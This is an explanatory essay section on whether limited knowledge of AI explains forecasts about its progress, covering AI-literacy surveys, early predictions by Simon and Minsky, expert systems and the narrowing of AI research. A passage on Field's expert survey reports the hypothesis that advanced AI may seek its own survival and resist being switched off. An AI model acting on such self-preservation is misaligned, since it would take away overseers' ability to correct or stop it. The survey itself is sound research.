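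Careless answers could also produce the link and its reversal. Someone who clicks at random gets a low test score and tends to answer near the middle of every scale. They will seem unusually keen on AI if attentive people would rather have a human do the task, such as inventing the dish, and reluctant if attentive people would rather have AI do it, such as scaling up the recipe. Carelessness is unlikely to explain everything, because the researchers used attention checks and the link survived a control for general knowledge, on which careless people should also score low. But it is a real problem in at least one sample, the undergraduates, 42% of whom failed their attention check, although the result there remained significant when they were excluded.

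### Willingness to use AI is not a forecast

We can't infer how fast someone thinks AI will progress from their attitude towards using it. A student may let a chatbot write an essay without expecting chatbots to improve much, while someone else may refuse to use one because they expect AI to become dangerously capable.

Beliefs about what AI can do now bear more directly on the disagreement about AI progress. The 1,000 online participants rated how capable AI was of seven tasks, including composing a song, driving a car and piloting a plane, and those with higher literacy scores thought it more capable. In a separate check with 203 people and 26 tasks, Tully and colleagues found no clear relationship between literacy and perceived capability. Neither result supports the idea that people who know less about AI overrate it.

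Only one result in the seven studies links less knowledge to an expectation of fast change. In the Ipsos survey, agreement with one of the four statements, that AI products "will profoundly change my daily life in the next 3–5 years", was higher in countries with less AI talent. But people in those countries may have seen less AI in daily life and so have more change ahead. The statement is also about the spread of products, which can be fast even if capabilities barely improve.

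Tully and colleagues measured AI literacy instead of trying to raise it, because it is hard to raise in a short time. Their studies therefore can't replace the teaching experiment that would test the narrow-knowledge explanation directly.

### Experts who know little about AI safety

Among people who work on AI, those who know least about AI safety tend to worry least about catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

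Respondents rated how well they knew eight terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four were from machine learning, ranging from the very general ("machine learning algorithms") to the specialised ("Markov random fields"). The other four were from AI safety:

- the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests
- scalable oversight, or ways to supervise systems that are more capable than people
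- instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival
- coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed

In the survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew at least a fair amount about it. The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

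Field found that experts' opinions fell into two clusters. Experts who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Experts who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The group that sees AI as a tool knew less about AI safety. Of the experts who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

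Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with safety research, but the correlations are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, because people who think the risks are exaggerated have little reason to read about them, and worried people may take up safety research and learn its vocabulary.

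The survey also included a small experiment in which respondents read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Respondents would also have learned much less from a short passage than from studying the field.

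One of Field's results does fit the narrow-knowledge explanation. Safety researchers were more inclined than academics to think that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI (on average 3.6 versus 2.4 on a five-point scale), and they were less familiar with the harder machine-learning terms. But the survey included only about ten safety researchers, and people who already expect AGI from current methods have more reason to go into safety research.

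The two sets of results don't suggest that knowing about AI has a single effect. People who scored higher on a general test were less willing to use AI and less afraid of it, while people who knew about safety research were more concerned.

### Hands-on use

People can use AI often without knowing how it works, and in Tully and colleagues' data less knowledgeable people used it more, so evidence about knowledge of AI can't stand in for evidence about experience with it. Anthropic's survey found that Americans who regularly use AI at work expect more of it by 2030 than people who have never tried it. Comparable British figures are about risk. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust in AI*, 56% of people who have never used AI see it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of weekly users. However, a King's College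 London survey of 2,055 UK adults found that having experience with AI does not mean being comfortable with it, according to Roar News, and that the share of people who see more risks than benefits rose above 50% between 2023 and 2026.

These comparisons group people by how much they use AI and don't account for which system they use. Someone who knows only a free or older chatbot may see mistakes that the strongest systems no longer make, and so underestimate recent progress. But people who use the strongest systems every day also see where those systems still fail. Anthropic's staff rate current systems about as highly as the public does but expect much faster improvement, so if better access has any effect, it may be on how fast people expect AI to improve.

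An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to use either one of the strongest AI systems or an older one for several months. Random assignment would rule out a selection effect. Both groups would forecast the same milestones before and after using the systems.

### Does ignorance explain public distrust?

Social scientists use the term "deficit model" for the assumption that people distrust a technology such as AI because they don't understand it. The assumption is common among AI researchers, according to *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), which reports a 2024 survey of 4,260 of them. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyses the same survey and argues that ignorance is a poor explanation for public mistrust of a technology.

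The researchers and the UK public chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. This agreement suggests that ignorance did not cause the public's worries. The groups disagreed far more about benefits. In a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics, 36% of the UK public said they did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers.

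Roshni Modhvadia, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, makes a similar objection in Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?*. She says that people have nuanced views of AI that don't depend on technical detail. Her evidence is *How do people feel about AI* (2025), the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes' survey of 3,513 UK adults about eight specific uses of AI. Black and Asian respondents were much more concerned than others about uses such as facial recognition in policing, which Modhvadia says disproportionately affects minority communities. People can have that concern without knowing how the software works. But only 18% of respondents knew that AI could be used to decide who is eligible for welfare benefits.

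Tully and colleagues' results slightly support the deficit model, because people with lower literacy scores were more afraid of AI's effect on humanity. But literacy accounted for only about 1% of the variation in fear. Even if ignorance caused all of that 1%, better education about AI would leave most of the fear in place.

O'Donovan and colleagues also claim support for the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people further away. In their survey, 51% of researchers think AGI is inevitable and 24% do not. This shows that researchers disagree with each other, but each of them could still be certain. The public, which is further from the technology, is less enthusiastic about it than the researchers are.

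The objection to the deficit model is stronger for trust in AI than for forecasts of its progress. People can decide whether they want the police to use facial recognition without knowing how a neural network works, but they may need technical knowledge to judge what AI will be able to do in ten years. AI researchers have had that knowledge for decades, and their old predictions can show how much it helped.

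## The expert-systems boom and earlier predictions of human-level AI

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell knew as much about AI as anyone, and they expected it to advance much faster than it did. Their forecasts are among the best-known evidence that people overestimate the pace of AI, and ignorance of the technology can't explain them. But people tend to quote the boldest forecasts from that period, and the later boom in expert systems mostly reflected hopes for useful business software, not human-level AI.

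### What the pioneers predicted

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the printed version of a lecture Simon gave in November 1957, contains four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

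They based this on programs that already existed, according to extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). One program had learned to tell two printed characters apart, another designed small electric motors, and their own could prove theorems. Simon warned his audience that such programs were "still very few".

The chess prediction came true 30 years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The others are harder to judge, because Simon and Newell didn't define what counted as an important theorem or say which critics had to approve of the music. A judge whom Simon considered competent had already called one computer's compositions aesthetically interesting.

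In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, thinks people exaggerate this one. Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But comparative advantage depends on relative ability, so people would have it even if machines were better at every job. The addition therefore softens Simon's forecast about employment more than his forecast about capability.

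Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, was more cautious in 1961, when he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his listeners' lifetime. By 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The most extreme forecast attributed to him, probably wrongly, appeared in 1970, when *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article had other serious errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing".

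The mathematician I. J. Good put the most effort into stating his uncertainty. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if anyone managed it within a century. That is a range of about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. Good's ranges were still too narrow, so he was overconfident in the technical sense as well as the ordinary one.

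These forecasts don't fit the narrow-knowledge explanation well. Minsky expected fast progress in 1967, though he knew enough about neural networks to write a book with Seymour Papert in 1969 on the limits of simple ones. Neural networks had raised high expectations too. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to lead to a computer that could walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

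### Dreyfus's criticism

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), written for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared the forecasts with the results so far. He found that AI projects tended to succeed early on easy tasks and then stall. The chess program built by Newell, Simon and their colleague Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. One reviewer praised a geometry program for discovering a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found that the proof was already known in about AD 300.

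Dreyfus explained the difficulty by describing how people play chess. A player first notices that part of the board looks promising, perhaps because a rook is undefended, and only then works through possible moves. The programs could only work through moves, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with each move they look ahead. If every position allows 30 moves, looking four moves ahead means checking 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences, and looking six ahead means 729 million. Programmers tried to limit the search with rules of thumb, but Dreyfus argued that these either excluded some good moves or left too many to check.

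Dreyfus concluded that further progress in such areas would need an entirely different kind of computer. Papert replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could exist.

Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus was largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. He also points out that when Dreyfus wrote "digital computer", he often meant one programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. On that reading, Dreyfus's argument leaves room for neural networks. But it is still wrong about chess, because Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions on faster hardware, without anything like a human player's sense of the whole board.

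### How common was the optimism?

Most early publications on AI contain no forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to write about the subject. If so, a collection of published forecasts would make the field look more optimistic than it was.

Some well-informed people were unconvinced at the time. In a 1961 panel discussion, John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", told John Pierce of Bell Labs that Pierce's view of computing was almost completely false. Pierce, who had said he was no expert on computers, was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered bets on what an existing IBM computer might eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait.

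Muehlhauser's main example of a sceptic inside the field is Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. On the same panel, Shannon said that efforts to simulate thought had met with "but qualified success", and in 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Muehlhauser concludes that Shannon had reasonable expectations. But *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes a more optimistic forecast that Shannon made in 1961, that within 10 or 15 years laboratories would produce something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame".

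A survey is better evidence of what the field thought, and the earliest one Muehlhauser found dates from 1972. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years, so the median answer fell between 1992 and 2022. Forecasts as bold as Simon's were a minority view by then, although most respondents gave a date that now looks too early. The survey also came after several public disappointments, so it can't show what the same people would have said in 1960.

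Those disappointments had started to reduce funding. After a 1966 report found no immediate prospect of machine translation of general scientific text, the US government stopped paying for translation research. In 1973 a report by James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI at all but two universities. Historians call such a period of low funding and confidence an "AI winter".

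### How an expert system worked

During the 1970s many researchers gave up on general problem-solving and began to build programs for narrow jobs. As Senator (2026) describes in *Implications for AI Research*, these expert systems kept their knowledge, a set of if-then rules, apart from the inference engine, the program that applied the rules. In principle a company could use the same engine for a new job by writing new rules.

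Suppose a company sells computers and wants a program to check that each order includes all the parts it needs. An expert might supply three rules:

- If the order has a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
- If the order has a controller but the cabinet has no free slot for it, add a second cabinet.
- If the order has a second cabinet, add a second power supply.

A customer orders a disk drive and a cabinet that is already full. The first rule applies, so the engine adds a controller. The second rule now applies, so it adds a cabinet, and then the third rule applies, so it adds a power supply. It stops when no more rules apply. This is forward chaining, which works from known facts to their consequences. Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion, such as "this order needs a second power supply", and looks for rules and facts that would support it.

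The system R1, also known as XCON, did this kind of work for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a maker of minicomputers. It was persuasive because it saved money, an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, according to a textbook by Russell and Norvig that Muehlhauser quotes. By 1988 the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and estimated that they saved $10 million a year. Other systems diagnosed illnesses or located metal deposits, jobs for which people need years of training.

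R1 was unusually profitable, though, so investors who judged expert systems by it were relying on one of the best cases. DuPont's systems saved an average of about $100,000 a year each, and R1 alone saved as much as 400 of them combined.

### Why expert systems disappointed

The three rules also show how an expert system could fail. Suppose the company starts selling a disk drive with a built-in controller. The first rule still adds a separate controller, which then requires an extra cabinet and power supply. A human clerk would probably notice the mistake, but the program would repeat it on every such order until someone rewrote the rule.

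Researchers call this weakness brittleness, meaning that a system becomes unreliable at or beyond the edge of what its rules cover. Mitchell's explanation is that the experts who supplied the rules relied on common sense without noticing it, so they never wrote it down.

Expert systems couldn't learn, so people had to enter all the knowledge and keep it up to date. This turned out to be the main cost, so companies struggled to sell "shells", which were inference engines with no rules in them. Customers wanted a program that already contained knowledge of their business. Makers of computers designed for AI software also struggled, because ordinary workstations became good enough at a much lower price.

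Senator gives another reason, unrelated to the quality of the rules. Diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's work, so a program that diagnosed perfectly would barely change how much a doctor could do. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument about AI today, distinguishing a new capability from its economic effect.

Expert systems survived as rule-processing features that software companies built into ordinary products, including Oracle's databases, and people stopped thinking of them as AI. They were useful but fell well short of what their promoters had promised.

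The forecasts that failed in the expert-systems boom were mainly commercial. The collection of published predictions that Muehlhauser examined contains only three from 1971 to 1992 about human-level AI, and all three extrapolate from computing power, not from expert systems. The boom is therefore good evidence that people can overrate a product, but weaker evidence that they overrate progress towards AGI.

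### The first-step fallacy

Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s made a more basic error in their forecasts. They assumed that their early successes had taken them a known fraction of the way to general intelligence. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel saw this in machine translation, where the first year's progress convinced many people that a working system was close. He pointed out that researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones.

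Suppose good translation requires solving 100 problems and researchers solve 80 of them in the first year. At that rate, they would solve the other 20 in three months. But if each of those 20 takes 50 times as long as each of the first 80 did, they will need another 12.5 years. If one of the 20 needs an idea that nobody has had, the early rate gives no information about when they will finish.

Dreyfus compared this reasoning to claiming that the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards reaching the Moon. He later called it the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Bar-Hillel. *Fortune* magazine warned its readers about the fallacy by name in 1982, near the start of the expert-systems boom.

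Mitchell describes three related errors. The first is assuming that tasks people find hard are also hard for computers. But checkers and intelligence tests proved easier for computers than matching a one-year-old's perception and movement. This error helps explain why expert systems impressed people so much. The second is describing programs with words such as "understand" or "learn", which suggest more ability than the programs have. The third is assuming that intelligence can be separated from the body.

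Mitchell makes the same point about the names of tests. A program can beat people on a "reading comprehension" test by using statistical shortcuts in the questions, without being able to understand texts in general. A high score can therefore make the field look further along than it is.

Yet an early success can be a real first step. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose only about 12 metres in 1926, lower than many trees, but the same method eventually took people to the Moon. The rocket's height didn't show how far the method could go. A better test is whether a method keeps working as the task gets harder, and on this test LLMs look more promising than expert systems. Expert systems needed new rules for each new subject, whereas one LLM can translate, write programs and answer questions about medicine, and scaling has improved all of these abilities. This is evidence that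 LLMs are progressing towards more general ability, but it doesn't show whether they will lead to AGI or how long that would take.

Sceptics can also misjudge which steps remain. In 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Mitchell listed conversational companions, self-driving cars and household robots among the technologies that had proved much harder to develop than many people expected.

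### Do experts predict better than other people?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them from the 1950s. They reduced each prediction to a single year, then compared the 62 they labelled "expert" with the 33 they labelled "non-expert". Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%). The two groups looked so similar that Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to the predictions.

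That conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how people reached their predictions, not whether they were experts. One of its categories, "expert authority", covered both experts who gave no reason beyond their own judgement and non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who used a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Several people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

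Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, as they did in AI Impacts' comparison, which used an edited version of the same collection. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The table also can't show which group is more accurate, since most predicted dates had not yet arrived.

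Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that 15 failed predictions had much the same time horizons as the rest, and took this as a sign that newer predictions might share the same errors. The similarity is weak evidence against the newer predictions, because a prediction can have failed only if its date has passed, so the failed group was bound to contain few long horizons.

Another problem with the collection is that its compilers found many of the forecasts within their own social circles. Of the 65 individual forecasts that Muehlhauser classified, 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists, 23 from interviews that one person conducted in 2011 and 2012, and only five from the earliest AI scientists.

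Two of Armstrong and Sotala's arguments don't depend on the mistaken column. First, the predictions often differ by 50 years or more, so many must be badly wrong. Second, experts tend to judge well when they make similar decisions repeatedly and soon learn the results. A chess player gets this feedback after every game, but someone who predicts AGI in 20 years may get it once, near the end of a career, or never.

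### Is the present boom like the last one?

Senator believes that the AI community has "minimal awareness" of earlier booms and the winters that followed. This is one experienced observer's impression, as he cites no survey of what researchers know. Awareness also did little to prevent the last winter. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, near the peak of the expert-systems boom. The moderator, Drew McDermott, warned that inflated expectations could end in disaster, and the winter began about five years later.

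Senator describes three ways in which a boom can end. In disillusionment, the technology fails to meet inflated expectations, funding dries up and researchers avoid the term "AI", as happened after expert systems. In realism, expectations come down gradually as people learn what the technology can do, and it becomes one tool among many. In an explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did. He hopes for realism and thinks it is the most likely outcome, but he gives no probabilities, so nobody can score his forecast.

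People who reject the comparison reply that LLMs have wide use, large revenue and measured gains that expert systems lacked. Wide use is the strongest of these points. By Senator's figures, 78% of organisations used AI for at least one function in 2024, and companies invested more than $252 billion in it that year. Investment in expert systems was about $1 billion in 1985, or roughly $3 billion at 2024 prices. But investment reflects what people expect as much as what the technology does, so a bubble would also produce a large figure. Senator also cites a finding that 95% of companies' generative-AI pilots are failing, but doesn't say how the researchers defined failure.

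Measured gains are weak evidence that the LLM boom is different from the expert-systems boom, because R1 had them too. An observer in 1986 could have cited R1's $40 million a year as proof that the expert-systems boom was different, but gains in one company didn't show that the same method would be profitable elsewhere. A better reason to doubt the comparison is that LLMs learn from text, so nobody has to write down their knowledge rule by rule, which was the main expense of an expert system. LLMs are still brittle in some ways, and Senator notes that what they learn from the internet may be inaccurate.

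A collapse in investment wouldn't settle the disagreement about capabilities either. AI research continued through the winter that followed the expert-systems boom, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov less than ten years after that winter began. A collapse might do more damage to research now, because training the largest models costs so much more.

The historical record is also short. Early AI and expert systems both disappointed, which makes two failures in two booms. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple method for estimating a probability from few cases, divides the number of failures plus one by the number of booms plus two, which gives a 3/4 chance that the next boom disappoints. Counting the internet as a successful boom lowers the chance to 3/5. The rule also treats every boom as equally relevant, and historians don't agree on where the booms begin and end. Senator dates the first AI winter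 from the mid-1970s to 1980, while the AI researcher Nils Nilsson called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

These numbers justify some doubt about confident forecasts, but they are too crude to support a confident prediction of failure. If LLMs disappointed, further progress would depend heavily on what else researchers could turn to. When expert systems disappointed, some researchers were already working on statistical methods that learned from data, and much of the field's later progress came from those methods. LLMs now dominate AI conferences far more than expert systems ever did, according to Senator, so fewer researchers may be working on alternatives.

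## How far AI research has concentrated on deep learning

AI research has concentrated heavily on deep learning, and since 2023 increasingly on LLMs. Many university AI courses still teach search and logic, so computer science students who take one probably learn about other kinds of AI at least briefly. The focus on deep learning gives the narrow-knowledge explanation some support, because that explanation depends on many people knowing only one paradigm. But researchers may have chosen deep learning because it worked better than the alternatives, in which case their narrow focus would be a response to evidence.

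### Measuring variety in research

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) measured the variety of AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before peer review. They downloaded all 1.84 million articles posted up to August 2020 and picked out those about AI, around 100,000 according to the OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*. An algorithm grouped the words in the abstracts into 750 topics. They dropped 193 of these, mainly groups of stock academic phrases, and calculated three measures of diversity from the rest.

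Balance is how evenly the papers are spread over the topics. The Weitzman measure adds up how different the topics are from one another and ignores how many papers each one has. The Rao-Stirling measure combines the two ideas. For every pair of topics, it multiplies their shares of the research by the distance between them, then adds up the results:

D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Two topics are close if they often appear in the same article. Suppose a field has three topics: speech recognition, translation and theorem proving. The distance between the first two is 0.2, and each is 0.9 from theorem proving. If each topic has a third of the papers, D is 0.22. If theorem proving shrinks to 2% and the other two have 49% each, D falls to 0.07 although no topic has disappeared, while the Weitzman measure does not change.

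Klinger and colleagues found that balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. The Weitzman measure levelled off at a different time. They repeated the analysis with another topic algorithm, with a wider definition of AI and with equal numbers of papers from each year, and mostly got the same pattern, sometimes with a decline at the end. By these measures AI research was still more varied in 2020 than in 2012, but its variety had stopped increasing, so "narrowing" is a strong word for the main result. The measures also depend on shares, and a minority method can lose share while more people work on it than ever. This is quite possible in a field where 60% of the papers appeared after 2018.

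The turning point comes earlier in a longer series of data. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 papers from AI journals and conferences between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics. They measured inequality between topics with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Inequality fell until about 2012 and then rose, and they think the rise may be due to deep learning. They call this consistent with the arXiv study, but the two differ for 2012 to 2017, when research became more varied in the arXiv study and less varied in theirs. The most likely reason is that few AI researchers used arXiv before 2012. Only 6% of the AI papers in the arXiv study are from 2012 or earlier, so its early figures describe a small group. In both studies, variety was no longer growing after 2017.

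Neither study measures variety of method directly. If researchers in one field divided their papers evenly among 20 topics, from medical scans to translation, but used neural networks in every paper, a measure based on topics would rate that field as more varied than one covering five topics with five different methods. Figures on method are harder to find, but Nesta, a British innovation charity, reports that the share of AI papers about deep learning has quadrupled since 2012, while the share using statistical methods has halved.

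The distinction between topic and method also affects how to read the best evidence against narrowing. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to label the topics of 13,388 papers that were popular on the website Hugging Face between May 2023 and April 2026. The entropy of the labels, a measure of how evenly papers are spread across topics, stayed around 7.9 bits, the value for about 240 equally common topics. Du and colleagues conclude that AI research is "broadening, not converging". Yet when they merged similar labels, five topics covered 56% of the papers: LLMs, vision-language models, multimodal LLMs, diffusion models (which generate images) and reinforcement learning, much of it used to train LLMs. The first four are deep learning, so methods may well have become less varied even though the topic labels have not.

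### Companies and universities

Companies took part in AI research about ten times as often as in other research on arXiv. To compare their work fairly with other AI research, Klinger and colleagues drew repeated samples of 1,000 papers with and without a company author. The company samples were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems and the hardware that deep learning needs. They did relatively little work on symbolic methods, statistical methods outside deep learning, health or ethics.

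The result is less clear for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them using 18 versions of a calculation that adjusted for how many papers each had published. Companies' research was narrower in 15 versions, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only five. Some of the narrowest organisations were universities, including MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, although the margins of error were wide.

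Those four universities also collaborate often with companies, and company papers receive about twice as many citations as others, even after adjustment for topic and year. A student at a leading university may therefore see less varied research than the field as a whole produces. Klinger and colleagues don't claim that companies caused the narrowing, because citations can't show whether a paper changed what anyone chose to study.

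### Counting papers on LLMs

Senator's evidence that LLMs dominate AI conferences comes from searching paper titles in the proceedings of the AAAI conference, one of the field's oldest, for "Large Language Model" or "LLM". *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports a larger count, based on 80,814 papers from five other leading conferences on machine learning, language and vision. It counts papers with "language model" among the keywords that a program extracted.

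| Year | AAAI titles naming LLMs | Papers with a language-model keyword at the five other conferences | Share of papers at the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | under 340 | under 4% |
| 2023 | 2 | 944 | 8% |
| 2024 | 72 | not reported | not reported |
| 2025 | 264 | 3,720 | 19% |

A title count misses papers that use an LLM but don't name it in the title, or whose titles say "ChatGPT" or "foundation model" instead. Senator's own history of expert systems suggests how large such a gap can be. Only six of the 19 papers in the expert-systems category at the 1983 AAAI conference had "expert" in the title.

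The count also includes papers that don't share the enthusiasm, such as those about what LLMs can't do. There are enough of these for *LLLMs* (2025) to survey them as a field of their own. Papers on hybrids that use a symbolic program to check an LLM's answers count too. Senator gives no totals, so his 264 titles can't be turned into a share of the conference. That weakens his comparison with expert systems, because the conferences of the 1980s were much smaller.

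In the keyword count, the number of papers without a language-model keyword almost doubled between 2022 and 2025, from about 8,400 to about 16,100. LLMs took a larger share of the field because the number of papers about them grew even faster. Much of the other work is still deep learning, however, and none of the five conferences specialises in symbolic AI.

The role of symbolic methods may also be changing in ways that paper counts don't show. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that they are moving from the core of AI systems to the interface with people, where explicit rules help people understand and supervise what a learned model does. If that is right, a researcher who works mainly on LLMs may still need to know some logic.

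### What AI courses teach

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, helps write guidelines on what every computer science student should learn. The table compares the recommended core hours in two editions of these guidelines and two later ACM drafts, *AI Version Alpha* (2022) and *AI Version Beta* (2023). The 2001 figures come from an outline headed *IS. Intelligent Systems (10 core hours)*.

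| Guidelines | Search | Knowledge representation | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4 | 4 | no core hours |
| 2013 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2022 draft | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2023 draft | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Machine learning has gained teaching hours, while knowledge representation, which is central to symbolic AI, has lost half of its hours. Search, also a classical method, has kept its place, partly because the drafts share three of its hours with the teaching of algorithms.

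Individual courses can be more traditional than the guidelines. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes the content of a spring 2026 course at the University of Washington Bothell as "squarely classical", including search, game-playing and planning under uncertainty. Its students could later take advanced courses in machine learning. A 2026 course at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro is built on logic, knowledge representation and search, and one at the New Jersey Institute of Technology runs from logic through Bayesian learning to deep learning. These three American courses are not a representative sample, but they show that students can still encounter several approaches to AI.

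Students can be introduced to an AI method without learning it well. Two hours on knowledge representation, for example, would hardly let a student judge what symbolic AI could achieve with more effort. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), researchers in knowledge representation who worry about this urge colleagues to make sure that new AI literacy courses cover their subject adequately. A survey that tests the narrow-knowledge explanation would have to ask which methods people have used, because most computer science graduates have heard of methods other than deep learning.

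### Why a dominant paradigm looks final

Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, explain how knowledgeable people could come to overrate the method they work on. They wrote for the Computing Community Consortium, an American group that helps computer scientists plan research. In their account, symbolic AI, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning each seemed to open a new age, produced useful applications, and then gave way to another approach.

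They think researchers find this hard to imagine happening again. The people who establish a paradigm talk about what it can do, and its limits become clear only later. Everyone else is busy using the new abilities and has little time to ask what comes next. The successor is also hard to recognise in advance, because its advantages become obvious only once people understand where the old method fails. In the 1990s, for example, few people could have predicted that neural networks would dominate 20 years later.

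Jensen and colleagues think some policymakers and members of the public wrongly believe that "AI is done, except for the scaling". They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On that rule, going from 100 to 1,000 units of computing power adds only as much intelligence as going from 10 to 100 did. Progress could continue without new ideas, but each further gain of that size would take ten times as much computing power as the last.

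The consortium's argument explains well why insiders might miss a coming change, but it can't show that one is coming, because a paradigm that really was final would also look final. Jensen and colleagues held roundtables with AI experts in early 2025 but did not measure how many researchers believe the present paradigm is the last. They also acknowledge that some people working within it already doubt, as Hassabis does, that it will be enough.

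AI could still progress quickly if the paradigm changes. Jensen and colleagues describe six futures, which they chose as possible but not necessarily likely: neuro-symbolic AI, brain-like hardware, AI with a physical body, groups of cooperating AI agents, AI designed around human teamwork, and quantum AI. Several could build on today's neural networks, and any of them might speed AI up, so someone who accepts the whole argument could still expect AGI soon.

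### Deep learning's years as an outsider

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more pointed explanation in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, an essay that seems to date from about 2022. Most of the core ideas of deep learning had been published by 1986, but computers were too slow and datasets too small to show what those ideas could do. Other methods became dominant, and neural-network researchers were told for decades that their approach would never work, but it eventually did. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this experience taught the field to treat sceptics as uninformed outsiders whom the next result will prove wrong. Deep-learning researchers may therefore dismiss the claim that no algorithm can predict well who will commit a crime, because it sounds like the earlier criticism of neural networks.

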